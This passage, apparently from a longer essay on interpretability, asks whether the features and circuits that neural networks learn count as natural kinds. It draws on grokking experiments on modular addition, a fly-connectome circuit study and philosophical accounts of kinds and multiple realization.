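In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule while keeping the task the same. A learning rule combines a method for working out how each weight affects the error, usually backpropagation, with an optimizer that uses this information to change the weights. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons each and were trained to add numbers modulo 31. With 13 learning rules, they memorized the training pairs and later generalized, but with four others they memorized the pairs and stayed near zero accuracy on new ones.

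All 13 successful rules produced a Clock-like Fourier computation, based on waves of a few frequencies, but it involved very different numbers of neurons. To measure this, the team took the overall size a<sub>j</sub> of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated an effective neuron count:

(sum of all a<sub>j</sub>)² / (sum of all a<sub>j</sub>²)

If four neurons have sizes 3, 1, 1 and 1, the count is 36/12 = 3. Four equal neurons would give 4, and one neuron with all the weight would give 1.

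With backpropagation and the common optimizer Adam, the first layer had about 154 effective neurons out of 256, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. Rescaling the learning signals to equal strength for every neuron, without changing their directions, raised the effective count to 254. Seven other optimizers gave counts between about 120 and 157. An eighth, Nero, which adjusts the signal separately for each neuron, gave about 252.

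The difference arises from a competition between learning and weight decay. Adam makes updates of similar size whether its input is large or small, and in these networks that input included the weight decay. If a neuron's learning signal is weak, most of its update comes from the decay, and its weights shrink. Sager and colleagues tested this explanation by reducing the decay for neurons with weak signals without changing the signals, which again gave about 254 effective neurons. When they scaled the signal and the decay together, the count stayed near 147.

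Equalizing the signals from the start lowered test accuracy from 99.8% to 97.6%, so those networks were not quite equally accurate. A better comparison starts from networks that had already learned the task with Adam. Some continued with the original rule and ended with about 156 effective neurons, while others switched to equalized signals and ended with about 254. Both groups ended at 99.7% accuracy, so the learning rule can change the size of a circuit without changing its accuracy.

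The size also depends on how one measures it. Taking each neuron's average activity into account gives about 88 effective neurons for ordinary training and 208 for training with equalized signals. In layers of 2,048 neurons, the weight-based counts were 332 and 2,046. When the team removed neurons one by one for as long as accuracy stayed at 95%, 33 to 98 were left in the ordinary networks and 138 to 229 in the equalized ones. A small extracted circuit therefore reflects the training and the extraction method as well as the task.

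The learning rule also affected the features. Networks trained with Adam needed about seven input frequencies to keep 95% of their accuracy, while those trained with deep feedback control needed about nine. Here too, the networks shared a method but used different features, as weak universality allows.

### Why a good fit does not identify the algorithm

Sager and colleagues had to rule out the Pizza algorithm before they could claim that every successful learning rule produced the same computation. They generated artificial tables of logits from the Clock and Pizza formulas and fitted each formula to the other's table. In both cases, the waves from one formula accounted for 81% of the variance in the other's logits, so a fit of 80% is no reason to prefer one algorithm to the other.

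The figure comes from the extra factor in the Pizza formula, which is the absolute value of a cosine. This factor averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, so the shared variance is (2/π)² ÷ 1/2 = 8/π², or about 81%. The shared variance is the same in both directions because it is a squared correlation.

The fits to the trained networks were often worse than this. Clock waves accounted for 57% of the variance with Adam, 42% with equalized signals and 90% with deep feedback control. Two other tests distinguish Clock from Pizza better. Adding Pizza waves to the Clock fit explained at most another 0.12% of the variance in the trained networks, compared with 19% in the artificial Pizza table. Distance irrelevance, which is low for Pizza, was at least 0.97 for every rule. These tests make Pizza unlikely, but much of the variance in some networks' logits remains unexplained.

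The architecture may also explain why no networks learned Pizza. These networks received the two numbers side by side, a design that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found produces networks at the Clock end of the scale. In the Clock and Pizza phase diagram, by contrast, changing the attention moved networks between the two types. The experiment shows that many learning rules lead to the same computation in one architecture, but it does not test those rules in a setting where both algorithms are common.

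### Counting solutions at a given tolerance

Counting solutions requires a limit on how much worse than the original a solution may be. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this limit can matter, using a simulation of part of a fly's nervous system. The simulation is based on a connectome, a map of neurons and their connections, and its 4,604 neurons produce a walking rhythm. Unlike the seed studies, which compare several networks, *ApproxBrain* looks for alternative circuits inside one network.

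Earlier researchers had reduced the model to 148 neurons: one that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons and three that connect them. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this circuit with 32 new random settings of the model's parameters. Its rhythm score fell by 0.017 on average. Removing any one of the three connecting neurons, or replacing one with its counterpart on the other side of the body, destroyed the rhythm in all 32 settings.

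When the average score was allowed to fall by up to 0.05, this was the only minimal circuit they found. At a tolerance of 0.10, the same model had at least three circuits of 148 or 149 neurons that were good enough. One replaced a connecting neuron with another and lowered the average score by 0.078, and another used four connecting neurons and lowered it by 0.090. Even the single solution at 0.05 is known to be unique only among the circuits they tested, since there are nearly 15 billion ways to choose three connecting neurons.

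The answer changes again if the tolerance applies to the worst setting instead of the average. The published circuit lost 0.332 in its worst setting, so it would fail at tolerances of both 0.05 and 0.10. Adding a fourth connecting neuron reduced the worst loss to 0.004. The smallest circuit known to pass this stricter test has 149 neurons.

The choice of task also matters, though the evidence is weaker. The team searched for one circuit that kept the original rhythm and another that kept enough individual motor neurons oscillating. Apart from the neurons that every circuit had to include, the two shared only three of 11. But the search for the first task returned a circuit of 155 neurons, although the published circuit performs that task with 148, so part of the difference may come from an imperfect search. The published circuit and the one for the second task share two of five connecting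 neurons.

The number of solutions also depends on what makes two solutions different. In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, Paclet and Duprat (2026) describe five neurons, four of which send signals to the fifth. If each signal is strong enough to activate the fifth neuron alone, the four count as interchangeable copies. If the connections are weaker and unequal, only certain combinations work, and these count as different solutions. The cells are the same in both cases, so the classification depends on whether the description of the circuit includes connection strengths.

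Paclet and Duprat argue that observing solutions under a single condition can show that there are several, but not whether they are interchangeable. They cite two versions of a circuit from a crab's stomach that behaved alike under normal conditions. One disturbance made them behave differently, but another did not.

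## Whether several solutions count against natural kinds

Counting solutions requires deciding which differences between networks matter. Philosophers have argued for decades about which differences matter for natural kinds, and their accounts differ so much that the same trained networks can be evidence against natural kinds on one account but not on another.

The claim that learned features are natural kinds can also mean two things. One is that features match real divisions in the world, as a curve detector would if it matched a real division among images. The other is that features form real groupings of network components, so that what researchers learn about one curve detector holds for others. Either claim could be true without the other. Kidney stones form a kind although they represent nothing, and two networks might represent the same real division with components too different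 to group together.

Neural networks are artificial, but this does not rule out either claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that natural kinds can include synthetic elements, because "natural" describes the grouping, not the things in it.

### Four accounts of natural kinds

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived the view that members of a kind share an inner structure. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but consists of another compound, XYZ. People there call it "water", but its different composition makes it a different substance. Essentialists generalize from such cases and hold that all members of a kind, and nothing else, have some intrinsic property that causes the other properties they share. They also hold that kinds must be discrete. Brian Ellis, an essentialist, argues that if one kind shaded gradually into another,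 the line between them would have to be drawn by people rather than found in nature.

On the essentialist view, perfect accuracy is surface behavior, like the look and taste of water. If two networks add by different mechanisms, "network that adds" is not an essentialist kind, but each mechanism still could be. The irreps of a group fit this account well, since nothing lies halfway between a three-dimensional irrep and a four-dimensional one. Clock and Pizza are a poor fit because the scores of trained networks are spread across the range between the two ideals.

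The frequencies in modular addition might be like isotopes. Many philosophers treat hydrogen's three isotopes as sub-kinds of one element, and circles of frequency 14 and frequency 2 could likewise be sub-kinds of one feature. Different seeds would then produce varieties of the same feature. Divergent solutions therefore limit what an essentialist can call a kind, but they do not refute essentialism. Some essentialists recognize natural kinds only in physics and perhaps chemistry, so they would not count network features as kinds even if every seed produced the same ones.

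Biological species are a problem for essentialism because evolution can change any trait their members share. Richard Boyd therefore proposed that a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is necessary, and the boundaries can be vague. In neural networks, training could be that mechanism. A proof by He and colleagues that each neuron in their model ends up with a single irreducible representation describes a process of roughly this type.

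On Boyd's account, members of a kind can vary, so some differences between networks trained from different random seeds are ordinary. But a kind extends only as far as the mechanism that holds its properties together. When Qian and Pehlevan added a penalty to training, their networks solved the same task without line attractors. A follower of Boyd would conclude that ordinary training, not the task, holds that cluster of properties together. Refuting the claim that the networks form a natural kind would require showing that their properties vary independently from seed to seed, so that knowing one doesn't help predict the others.

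In *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, Khalidi (2018) agrees that kinds are clusters of properties but adds that these properties have a causal order. A few core properties bring about the others through recurring processes, which is why knowing a thing's kind helps predict its behavior. Unlike Boyd, Khalidi does not think every kind needs a mechanism to hold its properties together.

In the simple-neuron model of modular addition, the relation between a neuron's two phases looks like a core property because other properties depend on it. Equal phases give a disc in the first layer and logits that depend on the distance between the inputs, while independent phases give a torus and remove that dependence. A network running on a computer is a physical process, so someone who changes its phases causes its activations to change. These consequences also follow by mathematical proof, which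 is not usually an example of causation, but the proof only establishes what the change will be.

Divergent solutions don't count against Khalidi's account of natural kinds. The account also helps distinguish important differences from trivial ones, because a difference matters if other differences follow from it. The order of the neurons in a layer is trivial because no other differences follow from it.

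John Dupré's "promiscuous realism" is the most permissive of the four. It allows many classifications that cut across one another, each useful for its own purpose. Biologists can sort organisms by ancestry or by diet, which groups some fungi, worms and bacteria together because they all eat decaying matter. Neither system is uniquely correct. A promiscuous realist would therefore reject Premise 1 of the argument from divergence, that the task or the world favors a single set of features, without needing evidence from networks. They could also accept both ways of counting the S5 circuits that follow a ten-element subgroup, as two when classified by their irreps and as one when classified by their cosets.

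On an account this tolerant, everyday categories can also qualify as kinds, so it is hard to say which features would not. Magnus discusses promiscuous realism in a chapter of *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds* called "The menace of triviality". If no set of networks could count against an account, the account gives no reason to expect the next network to have the same features as the last one.

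### The history of a run

Suppose two networks have the same data, task and architecture, but only one has a certain feature. The data can't explain the difference, so the feature must result partly from the history of that training run. This is the best argument against treating learned features as natural kinds, and it does not depend on a clever choice of description. For example, four transformers multiplied the permutations of five objects perfectly, but two used one four-dimensional irreducible representation and two used another.

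Realists usually argue that categories that support good predictions probably match real divisions, since otherwise their success would be luck. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave an evolutionary version of this argument, in which human standards of similarity work because natural selection shaped them by trial and error. Training might shape a network's features in the same way. But such selection explains only why the features are good enough. When two different sets of features work equally well, we cannot infer from their success that one is the true set. An instrumentalist, who regards features as tools for lowering the loss, can explain their usefulness just as well and can readily accept that several sets work.

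Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" sharpens the difficulty. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, say 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds found after 2050. Similarly, the two grammar rules that Qin and colleagues studied both fitted every training question, and with mixed data the seed influenced which rule a model followed.

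Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have successfully used it more often. An instrumentalist can say much the same about features. In the lottery that He and colleagues describe, the irrep with the largest share of a neuron's starting weights can take over the neuron. The winning irrep is also entrenched, although nothing in the task favors it.

The argument's weak point is the inference that a feature reflects nothing beyond the run because the seed determined which feature appeared. A piece of carbon may be diamond or graphite depending on its history, but both are real materials with predictable properties. Similarly, the seed determined which irreps of S5 appeared, but the mathematics of the group had already fixed the possible ones.

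The attractor reply builds on this point. Natural kinds can be numerous, as in the periodic table, which has more than a hundred entries. If a task has a few separate solutions, and many runs reach each of them, then researchers who identify a network's solution can predict its other properties from networks of the same type, which is why people want natural kinds. The reply also raises a question that instrumentalism leaves open, which is why more than nine in ten of the flip-flop networks had the usual number of fixed points when tools for lowering the loss could be endlessly varied.

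An instrumentalist can answer that ordinary training favors certain tools, and the results from the penalized networks suggest that this is partly right. But if training consistently produces the same few types, researchers can study and use that regularity, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to.

The attractor reply establishes a claim about networks, but it does not follow that the features of each type of network match divisions in the world. The 12 BERT copies in the smaller basin may well be a recurrent type of model, yet they seem to treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words, and English sentences have an order. Both claims hold for group multiplication, because mathematicians know independently that irreps belong to the structure of the group, but nobody has an independent list of the divisions in language to check a model's features against.

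Writers on interpretability often make the claim about networks and the claim about the world together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, unseen things that researchers posit to explain what they can observe. They also say that the world contains regularities, that the training data inherits them, and that a network generalizes to the extent that it captures them.

The comparison with particles still holds if networks compute differently, since each network could have its own unseen parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that every network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its own internal structures, but this doesn't require two networks to have the same one. Differences between networks are a bigger problem for the argument from regularities in the world to features in the network, because different features can capture the same regularity. For example,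 circles of frequency 14 and frequency 2 both capture the way numbers wrap around at 113.

### Money, jade and temperature

Philosophers of mind have argued about a similar case since the 1960s. Humans and octopuses may both feel pain although their brains are very different. If so, pain is multiply realized, meaning that one higher-level kind can consist of several lower-level kinds. The analogous question for neural networks is whether "the addition circuit" names one kind of thing when different circuits perform modular addition.

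Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argues that things this varied can still form a kind, using money as an example. Gresham's law is the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People can pay with wampum, dollar bills or a signed check, so a physical description of all payments would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unlike things joined by "or", but the law could still be true. For Fodor, the kinds of a science are roughly whatever its laws are about, and one such kind can include things that belong to different physical kinds.

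Fodor also considers what would happen if economists recognized a separate kind for each physical form money takes. They would avoid exceptions to their laws only by giving up general laws. He therefore prefers general laws with exceptions and expects a lower-level science to explain the exceptions.

Modular addition has at least one law like this. The number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, whichever type of attention a transformer has. The one-hidden-layer networks that use every available frequency are an exception. On Fodor's view, the exception needs a lower-level explanation, but researchers can keep the general kind while they look for one.

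Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, uses the example of jade to argue for the opposite conclusion. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If millions of recorded samples of green jade all turned out to be jadeite, they would be positive instances of "Jade is green", but none would be evidence about nephrite. A law should be projectible, meaning that observed cases should support predictions about new ones. Kim concludes that jade is not a kind that can appear in laws.

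Without this restriction, confirmation would be too easy. Observing many Fs that are G would confirm "everything that is F or H is G", and therefore "every H is G", even if nobody had examined an H. Someone who had studied only Clock networks could then claim evidence about any other network.

Kim's more general argument starts from the principle that science sorts things by their causal powers. Each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. If those states differ in their powers, pain divides into as many kinds as it has realizers, and no single science of pain is possible. We still have a concept of pain, just as we have a concept of jade, but it need not pick out a kind in the world.

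Suppose a team studies a hundred addition networks that use constant attention. Each network fails at particular distances between the two inputs when reduced to one circle, and the team announces this as a law about addition circuits. Model B, which Zhong and colleagues published as their Clock network, also adds perfectly, but its accuracy after the same reduction does not depend on distance. The team studied only one kind of addition network, like someone who generalizes about jade after testing only jadeite.

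This leads to a dilemma for anyone who speaks of "the addition circuit". If the mechanisms are alike in the ways that matter, the networks have not diverged much, but if they are unlike, a finding about one type need not hold for the next network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a similar dilemma from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro. Two corkscrews that differ only in color do not realize the function in different ways. If two devices do work differently, the laws they share are "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice.

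"All addition networks add" is certainly a dull generalization, but the logarithmic law lets us estimate how many frequencies a network will use for an untested modulus. The dilemma is therefore less strict than it looks, because two mechanisms can be similar enough for one prediction and too different for another.

Temperature shows the same thing in physics. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, it depends on the vibrations of the particles. It is realized differently again in a plasma, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Reductionists often cite this example to show that a reduction can hold for one type of matter at a time. But it also shows that a multiply realized quantity can appear in general laws. A physicist can predict that heat will flow from a hot solid to a cold gas without knowing how either temperature is realized.

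Other philosophers reject Kim's conclusion about psychology itself. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, denies that multiple realization disqualifies psychological kinds. Weiskopf (2011), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, uses research on early vision to argue that different species' mechanisms can converge on common functional properties at several levels. If so, psychologists do not have to invent a vague category to cover unlike cases. These replies show that unlike mechanisms can form a useful kind, but whether addition circuits form one depends on what the networks have in common.

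Kim thinks that multiple realization still allows research through "local reductions", which explain human pain by human brains and reptilian pain by reptilian brains. For networks, this would mean a separate account of each type of solution. Kim admits that the types might be so narrow that studying them is no longer worthwhile. Human psychology is possible only because people happen not to differ hugely in the relevant ways. If they did, each person's mind would still depend on that person's brain, but scientists could say little about people in general.

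The same may be true of language models. Trott distinguishes research that aims at general claims from research that describes a single case, and argues that mechanistic interpretability is mostly of the first kind. But it is unclear what population of models the general claims are about, or what would make a sample representative. Trott lists five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond:

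- They perform the same function.
- They form at the same stage of training.
- They have similar positions in the network.
- They have similar relations to other components.
- They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

This list is more useful than a single verdict of "same" or "different", because a finding can generalize in some respects but not others. Trott's best example of a circuit that generalizes is the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Across models, induction heads have the same function, form at similar stages, connect to other heads in the same way and tend to have similar relative positions. Trott suggests that this is partly because their function is closely linked to next-token prediction.

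### Matching the level of detail

Bechtel and Mundale (1999) argue in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* that much of the apparent evidence for multiple realization arises because philosophers describe psychological states broadly but brain states in fine detail. Philosophers count both an octopus and a human as hungry because both look for food, even though they look for different food in different ways. But they treat small differences between the two brains as enough to make the brain states different.

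Bechtel and Mundale recommend describing mental states and brain states at the same "grain", or level of detail. At a coarse grain, neuroscientists already match brain areas across species. Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the cortex in the early twentieth century, drew on 55 species and gave the same number to areas that seemed to correspond. At a fine grain, brains differ across species, but so do states of hunger. Either way, there are far fewer apparent cases of one mental state with several realizations.

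The argument from divergence has a similar mismatch. It compares about the broadest possible description of what two networks do, their equal score, with a very detailed description of how they do it, a list of their frequencies. A more detailed description of their behavior would show differences there too. The right answer's lead depends on the distance between the inputs in a Pizza circuit but not in an ideal Clock, so strictly speaking the two networks do slightly different things.

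This does not save Premise 1, which claims that a broad fact (the task) fixes a detailed one (the features). Testing that claim requires describing the task broadly and the features in detail. In a 1997 conference version of their paper, Bechtel and Mundale themselves say that the right grain depends on the reason for the comparison. The mismatch in grain is a problem only for someone who also claims that the two networks have exactly the same function.

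It is also hard to tell when two grains match. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a post on a philosophy blog, points out that visual abilities can be ordered from general to specific, as with vision, color vision and trichromatic vision, but it is unclear what series of biological parts would match that order. Neural networks have weights, neurons, circuits and algorithms, but nothing determines which level of behavioral detail corresponds to each.

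Without a rule for how detailed a description should be, a critic can argue that all neural networks use the same algorithm under a broad enough description, because they all multiply numbers by weights and add up the results. An opponent can reply that under a detailed enough description, two networks use different algorithms even if they differ only in the last decimal place of one weight. If both arguments hold, the number of solutions to a task depends only on which description someone prefers.

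Kim was not writing about grain, but Kim's paper has an example that answers each charge. For the first, the example is jade. The name groups two minerals together, but samples of one provide no evidence about the other, so the unity is empty. For the second, the example is emeralds. Someone could divide them into African and non-African emeralds and split "all emeralds are green" into two laws, but this would make no difference, because the two groups are similar enough that samples from Africa are good evidence about the rest.

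So the test for dividing cases into separate kinds is whether evidence from one group supports conclusions about the other. Kim and Fodor disagree about pain, but both could accept this test, because both tie kinds to generalizations that hold beyond the observed cases. Physicists already work this way with gases. The molecules of a gas can move in indefinitely many ways at the same temperature, and they don't treat each way as a separate kind of heat.

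The order of a network's neurons doesn't affect what kind of solution it has learned, just as an emerald's origin doesn't affect what kind of stone it is. The same is true of the difference between a single circle of frequency 14 and one of frequency 2 when the modulus is prime, because everything true of one holds for the other once the numbers are relabeled. Irreps of different dimensions have no such relabeling, so evidence about one may not hold for the other.

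The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, the broad description that McCracken and colleagues gave of nearly all addition networks, passes the test for some predictions but is too broad for others. We can estimate fairly well from the work behind it how many frequencies a network will use, but we cannot tell from the description whether the network's logits will depend on the distance between the inputs. The choice of label is still not a matter of taste, because experiments show which predictions hold.

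A current dispute about large models also depends on the level of comparison. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) summarizes both sides. According to Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models' representations approach one shared statistical picture of reality as the models become more capable, even if they had different objectives or learned from different types of data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that the evidence for this overall convergence became much weaker when they corrected the similarity measures for model size, but that the representations still matched in their local neighborhoods, meaning which items are most similar to a given item. They call this alternative the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

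Two models might both place sparrows close to finches, for example, but differ in where they place birds relative to tools. A realist who thinks of kinds as clusters could accept this, but not one who expects a single best map of the world. Neither result is much evidence about features, however, because the measures compare relations among inputs and do not identify what a network represents or how it uses those representations. Pierucci and colleagues add that two models could converge on a distinction for which people have no concept, so even full convergence would not show that models divide the world as people do.

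### Tests for the attractor reading

The idea of several attractors can explain any result too easily, because we can say that networks that match reached the same attractor and networks that differ reached different ones. Four tests would make the idea easier to refute.

The most demanding test is to predict the set of solutions before training any networks. This is possible for group multiplication because mathematicians already have the list of irreps. But the complete list can describe any weights, even random ones, so a useful prediction has to be narrower, for example that each neuron will use a single irrep or that only certain combinations will occur. Marchetti and colleagues made this type of prediction with their formula for the order in which networks learn irreps. The neuron counts that Wu and colleagues calculated might explain why small S5 networks favor some irreps, but that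 explanation came after the results. Nobody predicted the two basins in the BERT study.

The solutions should also form separate clusters on a measure that researchers choose in advance. People have distinct blood types but a continuous range of heights, and trained networks could resemble either. A clustering program may divide a continuous range into two groups, so researchers need to check for a real gap between them. In the artificial-English experiments, the runs that settled on a rule lay at opposite ends of the scale, although other runs never settled. Addition networks with ordinary attention seemed closer to a continuous range, since their scores varied widely. If no gap appears in a large sample, it is better to ask how Pizza-like a network is than whether it is Clock or Pizza, and the attractor reading fails for that case.

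A third test is whether each solution appears about as often in a new set of seeds as it did in the first. Of the 100 BERT copies, 12 were in the smaller basin. If 12% is the true share, about 95% of new batches of 100 should have between 6 and 18 copies there. Much smaller samples are nearly useless for this test. When two of four transformers use a certain irrep, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Even with 50 networks per sample, a solution that appears in 5% of runs would be absent from about 8% of samples, so the six-dimensional irrep of S5 may be rare rather than impossible.

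Finally, knowing which solution a network has should help predict behavior that wasn't used to sort the networks. This test turns Kim's demand for projectibility into an experiment. It matters most, because a grouping that fails it is no more useful for prediction than the category "jade". The BERT basins partly pass. Juneja and colleagues found them using only ordinary sentences, yet knowing which basin a copy is in helps predict how well it does where the word-overlap shortcut fails. But most of the variation between copies remains unexplained.

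For modular addition, a good version of this test would use several hundred networks that differ only in their seed. Researchers could sort them by the relation between their neurons' phases and, before running circle isolation, record which sums each network should then get wrong. The sorting should also predict results better than simpler measures do. The BERT basins also differed slightly in ordinary accuracy, so a fair comparison would check how well ordinary accuracy alone predicts each copy's results on the difficult sentences.
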